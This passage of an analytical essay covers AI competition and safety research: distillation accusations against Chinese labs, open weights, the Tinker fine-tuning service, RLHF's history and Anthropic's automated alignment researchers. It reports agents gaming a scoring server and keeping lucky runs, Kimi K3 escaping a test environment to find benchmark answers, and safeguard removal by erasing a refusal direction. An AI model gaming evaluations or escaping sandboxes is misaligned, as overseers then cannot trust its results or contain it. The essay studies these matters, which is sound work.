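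The accused labs have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed covered the February accusations, and Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times in June. The Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute, who called distillation standard practice and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". China's Commerce Ministry said that similar accusations by US officials had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Neither Tian's comments nor the ministry's statement addresses the account records.

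Distillation from 23 million exchanges can't replace the first, most expensive stage of training, but it would provide a very large amount of data for the later stages. If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), Moonshot would have collected 46 billion tokens, about 0.13% of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models. For later-stage training, the s1 project needed only 1,000 worked solutions to make a model much better at competition maths.

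Claude's answers are useful for more than imitation. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. It also says labs use Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks. Both uses are relevant to K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The alleged campaign from May to July came just before or during that work, but the timing doesn't show that Claude's answers went into the model.

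Follower labs can get help from a new model soon after its release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The September report also accuses Moonshot of secretly passing customers' requests to Claude, so that people who thought they were using Kimi got Claude's replies. That would have given Moonshot real questions paired with strong answers. It would also cast doubt on any test run through Moonshot's own service. Outsiders can avoid this problem by running the published weights on their own machines.

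I doubt that distillation explains all of K3.1 Pro's performance. On a second Artificial Analysis index, it scored 55 at launch, above Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A model that only copied its teacher models would be unlikely to outscore two of them, though heavy tuning for benchmarks could produce the same result.

### Published methods flow both ways

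The third route carries at least as much help from followers to leaders as from leaders to followers. Moonshot released a technical report for Kimi K3, along with code for training and for running agents at scale. Moonshot said the new design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of compute. DeepSeek had published the training method behind R1, and others copied the method within days.

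Anthropic and OpenAI publish far less than Moonshot does about how they train their models. A leading lab can therefore read Moonshot's report, test the ideas with more chips than Moonshot has, and keep the results private. As with Muon, the lab with the largest training runs gains the most. Followers can thus shorten the time left for safety work even if they never catch up.

### What chips still prevent

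By Greenblatt's formula, a lab with half as much compute for experiments does research about 73% as fast (2^(−0.45)). Its staff would have to be about 1.8 times as productive to make up the difference. Chinese labs get much of their best compute from American chips, and the US government has been cutting off the supply. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

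Until recently, a Chinese lab could rent chips in another country without importing them. Since 19 November, the US has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to chips abroad.

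Releasing models less often would substantially increase Moonshot's average lag. If each major release is two months behind the frontier and there are no upgrades in between, a release every six months means the lag grows from two months to eight and averages five. With a release every twelve months, it averages eight, even if Moonshot still gets within two months of the frontier each time, which it probably wouldn't.

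Scarce chips also make answers from a rival's model more attractive, because those answers save a lab some of the experiments it doesn't have the chips to run. Anthropic argues that chip limits also hinder distillation, because a lab needs advanced chips to use the answers at scale. Both effects seem real to me, but I don't know which is larger.

### Is Moonshot more careless?

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data and reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to preserve general coding skill. In *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". These precautions fit poorly with the usual worry about follower labs, which assumes that they take less care than the leaders.

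It then measured what the cuts had done, using an in-house test of attacks on real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed. But they undid only about a sixth of the improvement since July, and the released model still solves well over twice as many of these tasks as the previous one. Moonshot argues that its release added little danger because a better hacking model was already available for download. If every lab reasons that way, each can release a model nearly as good at hacking as the one before it, without any lab ever holding back. Still, Moonshot did more than a company indifferent to misuse would do, and it was unusually frank in publishing the uncut version's score.

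Moonshot may also have had legal reasons. A week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. Moonshot must have decided on the cuts before the proposal appeared, though it could have anticipated the rules.

Its earlier record is worse. In the government tests, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In August, it escaped from a testing environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. But OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment in July, so Kimi K3's escape is weak evidence that follower labs are less careful than leading ones.

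The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes a broader comparison called the *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese labs Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, as did the American companies xAI and Meta. Alibaba received a D−.

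The main gap in those grades is between the three leaders and everyone else, and nationality explains little. This gives some support to the assumption about followers. However, the index is based only on what companies disclose, so it partly measures how much they write about safety. It's also a year old and doesn't cover Moonshot. I also think a C+ is too low a grade to want the leaders to speed up.

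### Weights that nobody can recall

Moonshot's care at release also has less effect than the same care would at Anthropic, because people can download the weights of Moonshot's models. Once they have, Moonshot can't withdraw the weights, add a filter or close an account, and anyone with the hardware can train the model further.

Running or retraining Kimi K3 costs too much for most hobbyists, but a criminal group with money could afford it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each. Holding them requires 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the $3 an hour per chip that Karpathy suggests, running the model costs at least $54 an hour, and retraining it costs several times more.

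Safeguards can be simple to remove. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusals in each of 13 open-weight chat models depended on a single pattern in the model's internal activity. When the researchers erased the pattern, the model stopped refusing harmful requests. Leaving out dangerous training data should be harder to undo, because the model has less hidden knowledge to unlock, but someone with a collection of hacking tasks could train the missing skills back in.

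The same experiment is a good argument for openness. The researchers could find the weakness only because they could inspect and alter the models' internals, which a company's paid service doesn't allow. Independent alignment researchers need published weights to study a system near the frontier this way, and with K3.1 Pro they got one about three months old. Open models partly make up for their lack of access to a leading lab's unreleased systems. Moonshot adds that open models let more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

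Whether this outweighs the misuse depends partly on how much time defenders have had. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 211 days after Anthropic first gave defenders Mythos Preview. That head start of about seven months is useful for the makers of major operating systems, but much less useful for a hospital that updates its software every few years.

### Who sets the pace

Follower labs do not determine when a dangerous level of ability first appears. They have been two to six months behind at each of the major releases Raschka lists. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, the best closed models keep open ones in "perpetual catch-up" by making new and more valuable tasks possible.

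Follower labs can make it expensive for a leader to wait. K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Opus 5.5, and Fortune (2026) reported when Kimi K3 came out that businesses were increasingly questioning the cost of American models. A leader can charge extra for a new ability only until an open model offers something similar, so a shorter lag means less time to earn back the cost of training. A 64-day lead also doesn't add much safety, by the same reasoning from Gan's scenario that applied to Anthropic's lead with Mythos Preview.

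Anthropic's accusations weaken the leaders' frequent argument that less careful rivals would overtake them if they slowed down. Anthropic says the Chinese labs' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". If so, a leader that paused would also slow its pursuers, particularly if it kept its newest model private. A follower that moved at half speed without this help would need 128 days to close a 64-day gap, and would then have to make further advances on its own. K3.1 Pro's results suggest that Moonshot could make some of those advances, so the leaders have some reason to worry, but they would keep their lead for longer than the lag alone suggests.

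I therefore think followers mainly put pressure on the leaders to hurry. They have much more control over when an ability guarded by a few companies later becomes available to anyone who can rent 18 chips. Safety work that relies on filters, account bans or a government order to a single company has to be finished, or replaced by something sturdier, before that happens.

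## Tinker and other shared research tools: who benefits

Leading labs, the labs that follow them, hobbyists and safety researchers rely on many of the same tools, so a better tool may speed up all of them. A recent example is Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, launched it in October 2025. Both capabilities and safety researchers used it from the start.

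### Renting the machinery

Fine-tuning a very large model takes many chips, plus software that divides the work among them and recovers when one fails. A Tinker customer supplies the data and writes a fairly ordinary program, and the company does the rest. As Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) explains, the program controls the training through four functions. In reinforcement learning, a customer might use them like this:

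1. The program asks the model to attempt some problems (`sample`).
2. It scores the attempts by any rule the customer likes, and Tinker calculates how to adjust the model so that the better ones become more likely (`forward_backward`).
3. It tells Tinker to make the adjustment (`optim_step`) and returns to the first step.
4. From time to time it saves the state of the training (`save_state`).

Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* points out that earlier services, such as OpenAI's, accepted a customer's data but applied the provider's own training algorithm. Tinker's customers can write their own, so they can use the service to study training itself.

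Tinker keeps costs down with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. For a table of parameters with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million entries. LoRA might instead learn one table of 4,096 by 32 and another of 32 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. These two tables have 262,144 entries in total, 1.6% as many as the original. Because the original model stays the same, many customers can share one copy of it, as SiliconANGLE (2025) noted at the launch.

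The saving matters most for large models. In December 2025 Thinking Machines added Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, to Tinker. Holding the model in memory would take seven H100 chips, even at four bits per parameter. A Tinker customer can switch to it from a small model by changing one line of code.

### Customers in both fields

Thinking Machines named four early users of Tinker. A Princeton group trained models to prove mathematical theorems, and a Stanford group trained one to reason about chemistry. A Berkeley group tested its own reinforcement learning method for agents that use tools over many steps. Redwood Research used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on difficult tasks in AI control, the study of how to safely use an AI that may be working against its users.

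Berkeley's project is the most clearly capabilities research of the four, since the leading labs also want better training for tool-using agents. Redwood's is the only safety project. But a company picks its launch examples for publicity, so they are weak evidence of how customers divide their time.

Redwood Research expected Tinker to make reinforcement learning experiments much easier and to lead to more safety papers that run them on large models. It had no strong view on whether Tinker was good for the world. Redwood had received early access in return for bug reports and the use of its name, so its neutrality is more informative than praise would have been.

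Tinker opened to everyone on 12 December 2025. Thinking Machines gave away credits for research and teaching, including $250 for each student in classes such as one at Duke University. The first customers were mostly researchers who already knew how to fine-tune models but did not want to manage chips. Businesses followed, including the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, and by October 2026 Thinking Machines was concentrating on what businesses wanted, such as speed and security.

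Customers may soon need less expertise. In a demonstration by Thinking Machines, the company's Inkling 2 Small model prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected mistakes while fine-tuning a small Qwen model. This took 4 hours and 17 minutes, cost $426 and cut the Qwen model's prediction errors by about 15%, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026).

Thinking Machines, which sells Tinker, also benefits. Fortune reported that when the company released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, its revenue came from Tinker. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) adds that the company was already training more powerful successors. A safety researcher who pays for Tinker therefore helps fund a capabilities developer, though any one researcher's contribution is tiny.

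### Rules that do not ask what the research is for

Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow the company to monitor customers and suspend those who pose a security risk. They forbid using Tinker to develop competing products or for purposes the company considers harmful. They do not distinguish between safety and capabilities research. The ban on competing products might stop some capabilities work, but it protects the company's business and would apply equally to a careful competitor.

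In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company argues that services like Tinker are a useful stage between selling a model's answers and publishing its weights, because the provider can still cut off someone who misuses the model. This argument is good for models whose weights are private, but much weaker for most of the models on Tinker, which anyone can already download. Tinker's terms also let customers download their altered versions of some open models, and the company can't monitor what happens to those.

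In August 2026 Thinking Machines began to offer grants of up to $50,000 in credits for safety projects on open-weight models, enough for more than 100 training runs at the price of the Qwen demonstration. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists topics including safeguards that survive further training, and ways to improve a model's defensive hacking skills more than its offensive ones. The grants are a simple way to make a general-purpose tool help safety research more than other AI research. They work only if the company can tell which projects are safety research, and attackers could also learn from work on some of the topics, such as finding out how dangerous a model becomes when someone deliberately retrains it.

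### The software and computers underneath

Tinker is a thin layer on top of much older shared tools. PyTorch, a free library that began at Facebook, does the calculations for building and training neural networks. Hugging Face's Transformers library gives thousands of published models a common format, so a researcher can switch models without rewriting the experiment. vLLM runs a finished model efficiently for many requests at once. Writing that kind of software is hard even with AI help. OpenAI's agents succeeded only a quarter of the time. Researchers get the models from Hugging Face's online repository and much of the code from GitHub.

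Nobody needs to declare a purpose to download these tools. Leading labs also benefit from the lowest layers. OpenAI, for example, made PyTorch its standard framework in 2020. These labs depend less on the upper layers because they can afford teams to write and tune their own versions.

Governments supply some of the computing. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to give academics access to chips, models and data. Its first priorities included safe and trustworthy AI, health care and the environment. The foundation also helps to fund an older programme, ACCESS, which allocates time on university supercomputers. Two papers from 2026 acknowledge ACCESS for time on DeltaAI, a machine in Illinois. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, which lists eight ACCESS grants, is about training methods, and *A Balanced Data Diet*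 is about teaching robots by reinforcement learning. Both are closer to capabilities research than to safety. They show that public money meant for academics also supports work of interest to the leading labs, though two papers can't show how the computing divides overall.

Shared services can also become crowded. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) counted nearly a billion commits, or saved sets of changes to code, in 2025. In early April 2026, Willison quoted GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, as saying that commits had reached 275 million a week. At that rate, there would be about 14 billion in a year. Weekly use of GitHub's service for automatically testing code had also risen, from a billion minutes in 2025 to 2.1 billion in a week that was not yet over.

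Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) suggests that people may be writing about as much code as before while AI adds many times that amount. Basil's Workshop's *Ninety Million Pull Requests* reports that GitHub blamed agents for the load. GitHub had planned in October 2025 to expand its capacity tenfold and later raised the target to thirtyfold. It also had two incidents within five days in April.

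The same account puts merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project has accepted, at 90 million a month, compared with GitHub's 2025 average of 43.2 million. They had only about doubled while commits rose 14-fold. Agents may save their work in smaller pieces, and many projects don't use pull requests, but the gap suggests that much of the new activity never becomes part of a project that other people maintain. That activity still burdens everyone who uses GitHub. If the service becomes unreliable, a large lab can move its code to its own servers, but a three-person safety group probably can't spare the time.

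### Tools built for safety work

Some shared tools come from safety researchers. Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2024, runs tests on AI models. A user supplies the tasks, chooses how the model may attempt them (including as an agent on an isolated computer) and sets a rule for scoring the results. METR uses Inspect to measure the length of tasks AI can complete, and Epoch AI uses it for general benchmarks. Inspect's public collection includes tests of programming, mathematics and science as well as tests of dangerous behaviour. A capabilities team needs the same kind of software to find out whether its new model is better.

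TransformerLens is a more specialised tool, created by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda to study what happens inside language models. It records a model's internal activity while the model processes a sentence, and lets the user change part of that activity to see how the answer changes. Students and independent researchers use it on open-weight models. A leading lab needs tools that fit its own private models, so it gains less from the software than from the discoveries people make with it. Interpretability discoveries do reach capabilities research. In 2022 Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a model that spot a repeated pattern and continue it. Later that year, a Stanford-led team used a test based on them to design H3, an alternative to the standard architecture for language models.

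Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates part of a safety audit. One AI model interacts with the model being tested, playing the user and the surrounding world in a long, invented scenario. Another reads the transcript and scores the tested model for traits such as deception and flattery. The UK AI Security Institute was among the first users. The scores help safety researchers find bad behaviour, but they can also help a company remove behaviour that puts off customers.

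All three tools probably help safety research more than capabilities research. The difference is largest for TransformerLens and smallest for Inspect, since both fields have to measure what a model can do. Tools built to automate safety research also help capabilities research, and the more general the tool, the more of its benefit will go to capabilities.

### Small groups gain the most speed

Thinking Machines says Tinker gives everyone the kind of training interface that frontier labs use internally. Redwood Research guessed that about 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at those labs instead run scripts on machines with direct access to the weights. Either way, the labs' researchers can already train their models without Tinker. Small groups often can't, so Tinker helps them much more. *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, a newsletter article about the launch, also expected academics, startups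 and mid-sized companies to benefit most.

In a hypothetical project, a small group needs ten weeks, six of which go into getting a large model to train on many chips. Tinker cuts those six weeks to half a week, so the group finishes in 4.5 weeks, 2.2 times as fast. A lab that had already cut that step to half a week with its own platform gains nothing.

The speedup is the same whether the small group studies deception or builds better agents. Safety research as a whole gains more only if small groups do a larger share of it than they do of capabilities research. If every small group becomes 2.2 times faster and the labs' speed doesn't change, the model from the first section gives these results, compared with ten years of safety work if nobody had the tool:

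| Small groups' share of safety research | Small groups' share of capabilities research | Speed of safety research (*b*) | Speed of capabilities research (*a*) | Years of safety work done in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 1.49 | 1.12 | 13.3 |
| 40% | 40% | 1.49 | 1.49 | 10 |
| 10% | 40% | 1.12 | 1.49 | 7.5 |

The top row seems closest to the truth. Universities and nonprofits do a good deal of safety research but can't afford the computing that frontier capabilities research needs. This is the best argument for public tools, and it is stronger than the argument for giving everyone a better research assistant, because the labs could use the assistant too. Even in that row, dangerous AI arrives about a year sooner, so legislators have less time.

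The shares also wrongly treat all findings as equally useful. A lab can apply a small group's method to a training run thousands of times larger, as Muon showed. A small group's safety finding protects people only if the developers of dangerous systems use it, and they have less commercial reason to adopt it than a capabilities finding. If outside capabilities findings spread more easily than safety findings, small groups account for more of *a* than their share of the work suggests, and the advantage in the top row shrinks.

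Tinker's design could also make leading labs more secure. Redwood Research thinks the labs should copy it for internal use. If researchers, whether people or AI agents, could train a model only through an interface like Tinker's, they would find it much harder to steal the weights or run the model unmonitored. Redwood thinks most research at the labs could probably continue under that restriction.

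### Human feedback as a test case

A method can start in safety research and still speed up the whole industry. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, helped develop RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. The aim was to get AI to do what people want even when nobody can write down a rule for it.

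In 2022, OpenAI showed how useful training with human feedback was for products. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

Two months later, Christiano (2023) defended the decision to work on the method. He argued that if the most promising way to align AI is to have people judge its behaviour, researchers need a working version before they can find out where it fails. He also thought human feedback had so far made little difference to companies' profits, because a model that imitates good answers is almost as useful and cruder fixes can deal with many obvious faults.

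One critic in the comments found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The critic thought human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, had done as much for capabilities research as an investment of about $10 billion.

Both sides probably overstated their case. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a newer model than the original GPT-3 and gave it a free, simple chat page, so human feedback doesn't fully explain its success. But a method that lets a small model beat one 100 times larger is clearly worth money, even though some of that gain came from first training the small model to imitate answers people had written.

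The more important question is how long the industry would have taken without help from safety researchers. One respondent in the same discussion doubted that the delay would have been long. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, so he would probably have done this or something equally good. The respondent also conceded to the critics that most of the methods meant to improve on basic human feedback had not worked well with GPT-3. Starting early therefore taught safety researchers less than they had hoped.

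We can use the first section's model to estimate roughly how much more productive safety researchers would have to be to make up for the lost time. Suppose dangerous AI was ten years away and the work on human feedback brought it six months closer. Safety researchers would then have 9.5 years, and would need to be 5.3% more productive over that whole period to finish as much work. If the method brought dangerous AI only one month closer, a gain of 0.8% would be enough. Models that follow instructions have surely helped safety researchers by more than 0.8%, and probably by more than 5.3%. But the calculation leaves out how much capabilities researchers gained from using the same models, as well as research that has to happen in sequence.

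The precedent shows that coming from safety research does little to stop a method from speeding up careless development once it makes products better. It doesn't settle whether the work did more harm than good. Safety researchers might have done more good by leaving basic work on human feedback to the companies that needed it for their products, and studying the failures that human feedback would not fix.

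### What usage data could settle

Counting downloads or commits would not show who gains more from a shared tool. A lab can download a library once and install it for a thousand engineers, while a student's automated tests may download it every night.

More useful data would show each project's field, the size of the group, how long the work took and whether it would have happened without the tool. A follow-up a year or two later could show whether a leading lab had adopted the result, since that determines how far a small group's finding spreads. Thinking Machines could collect much of this, and its terms already allow it to share aggregated usage data. But customers would have to state the purpose of their projects, and some would have reasons to describe capabilities research as safety research.

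The company could use its grants to measure how much Tinker speeds up small groups in safety and in other AI research. If it received more good applications than it could fund, it could choose among the closest candidates by lottery, separately for each field, and then compare what the winners and losers produced. Losers could still use any other tools, which would avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, where programmers refused to work without AI.

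They would show nothing about research inside the leading labs. For that, the labs would have to publish separate figures for their safety and capabilities teams.

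## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: a large gain on one safety problem

Labs have not published separate figures for their safety teams, but Anthropic has tested how much safety research AI can do on its own. In April 2026 it reported that a group of Claude agents had done far better than two of its researchers on an open alignment problem, at a cost of about $18,000. This is some of the best evidence that safety research can gain as much from AI as capabilities research does. How far the result applies to other safety research depends on how typical the problem was.

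### Can a weak model teach a strong one?

People may one day have to train AI systems smarter than themselves. They will make mistakes when they judge such a system's work, and a system that learns to copy their judgements will copy the mistakes too. Ideally, the system would treat their feedback as imperfect hints and use its own knowledge to work out what they meant.

Nobody can test this on a superhuman system yet, so researchers use two existing models. A weak model, the teacher, stands in for the human supervisor, and a stronger one, the student, stands in for the superhuman system. In Anthropic's version, the teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The teacher labelled the training examples, some of them wrongly, and the student learned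 from those labels without seeing the correct answers.

The score is the "performance gap recovered":

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% right and the student would get 80% after training on correct answers. If the student gets 65% after learning from the teacher, it has recovered 5 of the 20 points, for a score of 0.25. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the teacher's errors did not lower the student's accuracy.

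### Nine agents and a shared forum

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best score of 0.23. The team then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same problem. Each agent had its own isolated workspace, where it thought of a method, trained the student and analysed the results. It sent the student's predictions to a server, which returned a score but not the correct answers. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and their code to a shared store, so they could build on one another's work.

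The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work. In the invented example, that would raise the student's accuracy from 64.6% to 79.4%. The $18,000 spent on model fees and computing came to about $22 per agent-hour.

Some of the methods were simple. One, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was surest about, and then more gently on all of them. Another scored 0.75 by keeping only the examples for which the teacher's label fitted how the student grouped similar texts. Agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

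The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as looking inside the student or reweighting the data. Without these, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people did. Making the agents follow a fixed sequence of steps also hurt their performance. Agents that were free to organise their own work ran a small test of an idea before committing to a full training run.

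The comparison with people was not quite even, because the two researchers were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents made far more progress for what may have been a similar cost. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic's researchers paid people in a later study. The experiment does not give a value for *b*, the speedup of safety research, because nobody knows how long the two researchers would have needed to reach 0.97.

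### Limits and cheating

People chose the problem and created the scoring. Anthropic later wrote that setting the direction was the only meaningful role people played, but that role mattered a great deal because it gave the agents a score to improve.

The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so the 0.97 partly reflects methods that happened to suit that test. Results on other tasks are a better measure of the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on coding problems, where the best human-tuned method scored about half that. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code.

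Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its own production training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so Anthropic may not have tested the strongest method at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the idea too crudely. They also warn that the agents' methods tend to exploit quirks of the models and data used to develop them.

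The agents also cheated. Some found shortcuts that let the student answer correctly without learning anything from its teacher. Others kept the luckiest training run, or used the scoring server to work out some of the hidden answers. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and when they blocked one trick, the agents found others. The team was able to detect and disqualify these entries because it knew the correct answers.

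### Ten more problems

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten common faults, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each fault already had several public tests.

Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier papers, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and an automatic check rejected any method that made the small model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

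For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held in models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But when agents worked to raise the score on a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Each fault needed three to five different tests, so people had to do a lot of measuring before the agents could be useful.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours developing a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Even if all five agents ran the whole time, model fees would be about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's day. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is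 the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The most important result involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model close to production. Claude Sonnet 5, which is slightly less capable, created training data for it. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. This partly answers the doubt raised by the Sonnet 4 result in April. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

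### Why safety research might gain more

Wen and colleagues say that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. A field that is short of people gains a lot from extra workers. Suppose there are 500 safety researchers and 5,000 capabilities researchers, and each field receives AI labour equivalent to 1,000 more people. The safety workforce triples, while the capabilities workforce grows by a fifth.

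That advantage disappears if labs divide AI labour the way they already divide people and chips. Under the ten-to-one split that Gan assumes for compute, capabilities research would get most of the AI labour.

A more reliable advantage for safety research is that some of it needs little compute. Each training run took less than two hours in the April experiment and about half an hour in August. A small nonprofit could afford the whole April project, whereas many capabilities ideas must be tested on a very large model before anyone can trust them.

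### Why the gain may not spread

Anthropic described the April problem as "unusually well-suited to automation". The agents had a score to raise, as they would in most capabilities research, and the Athanor campaign showed that similar agents do well in that research too.

Much alignment research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes "crisp" tasks, on which experts can agree whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, on which they may not. It argues that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment than in capabilities research. Alignment researchers want to know what a powerful system would do when it could cause serious harm, but they can't safely test this directly. They have to study weaker models or artificial situations and judge how much these reveal about the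 real case.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) also concedes that measuring success is "enormously challenging", even though researchers have tests for common alignment failures. A model may pass every test for known faults and still have a fault that nobody has thought to test for.

AI may also improve first at tasks with checkable answers because of how companies train it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning on such tasks could make AI systems better at capabilities research than at alignment research.

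Some alignment experiments are slow, too. In 48 hours, an agent can do at most 96 half-hour training runs in a row. If a fault appears only after a model has worked for two days, the agent gets one attempt. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities as the remaining faults get harder to observe.

Success on the April problem could also help capabilities research. Anthropic hopes that better ways for weak models to teach strong ones would let it train AI on tasks that nobody can score reliably, such as planning research projects. Capabilities researchers want that skill too, so a general solution might raise *a* along with *b*.

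The arguments about compute and about scores pull in opposite directions, and a rough calculation shows how they trade off. Suppose AI makes 80% of capabilities researchers' work ten times faster. By Amdahl's law they become 3.6 times faster, and by Greenblatt's formula the wait for compute reduces the gain in research speed to 3.6^0.55 ≈ 2.0. Suppose safety research needs less compute, so that the exponent for its labour is 0.8. Compared with ten years of safety work without AI help, the results are:

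| Share of safety work that AI makes ten times faster | Speed of safety research (*b*) | Years of safety work done in time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| 65% | 2.0 | 10 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 13.7 |

The shares and the exponent of 0.8 are invented. Under these assumptions, safety research can keep up even with noticeably more work that AI can't help with, but it falls behind if only half of its work suits the agents.

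### How AI does at auditing and interpretability

Some evidence comes from tasks that are less well defined than raising a score. In an alignment audit, an investigator looks for bad behaviour in a model without knowing what form it takes. Researchers can test investigators by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether the investigators find it.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three agents that audit models. One looked for a hidden goal in a model trained to keep it secret. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Another wrote tests for a named behaviour, and in 88% of its attempts the tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it did so by producing many suspicious conversations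 for a person to read. Anthropic used the agents in its audit of Claude 4.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and had been trained not to confess it. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour about 37% of the time. With a tool that generated many varied prompts, the rate rose above 50%. The scoring was lenient in both cases, because the agent could make up to ten guesses about each model.

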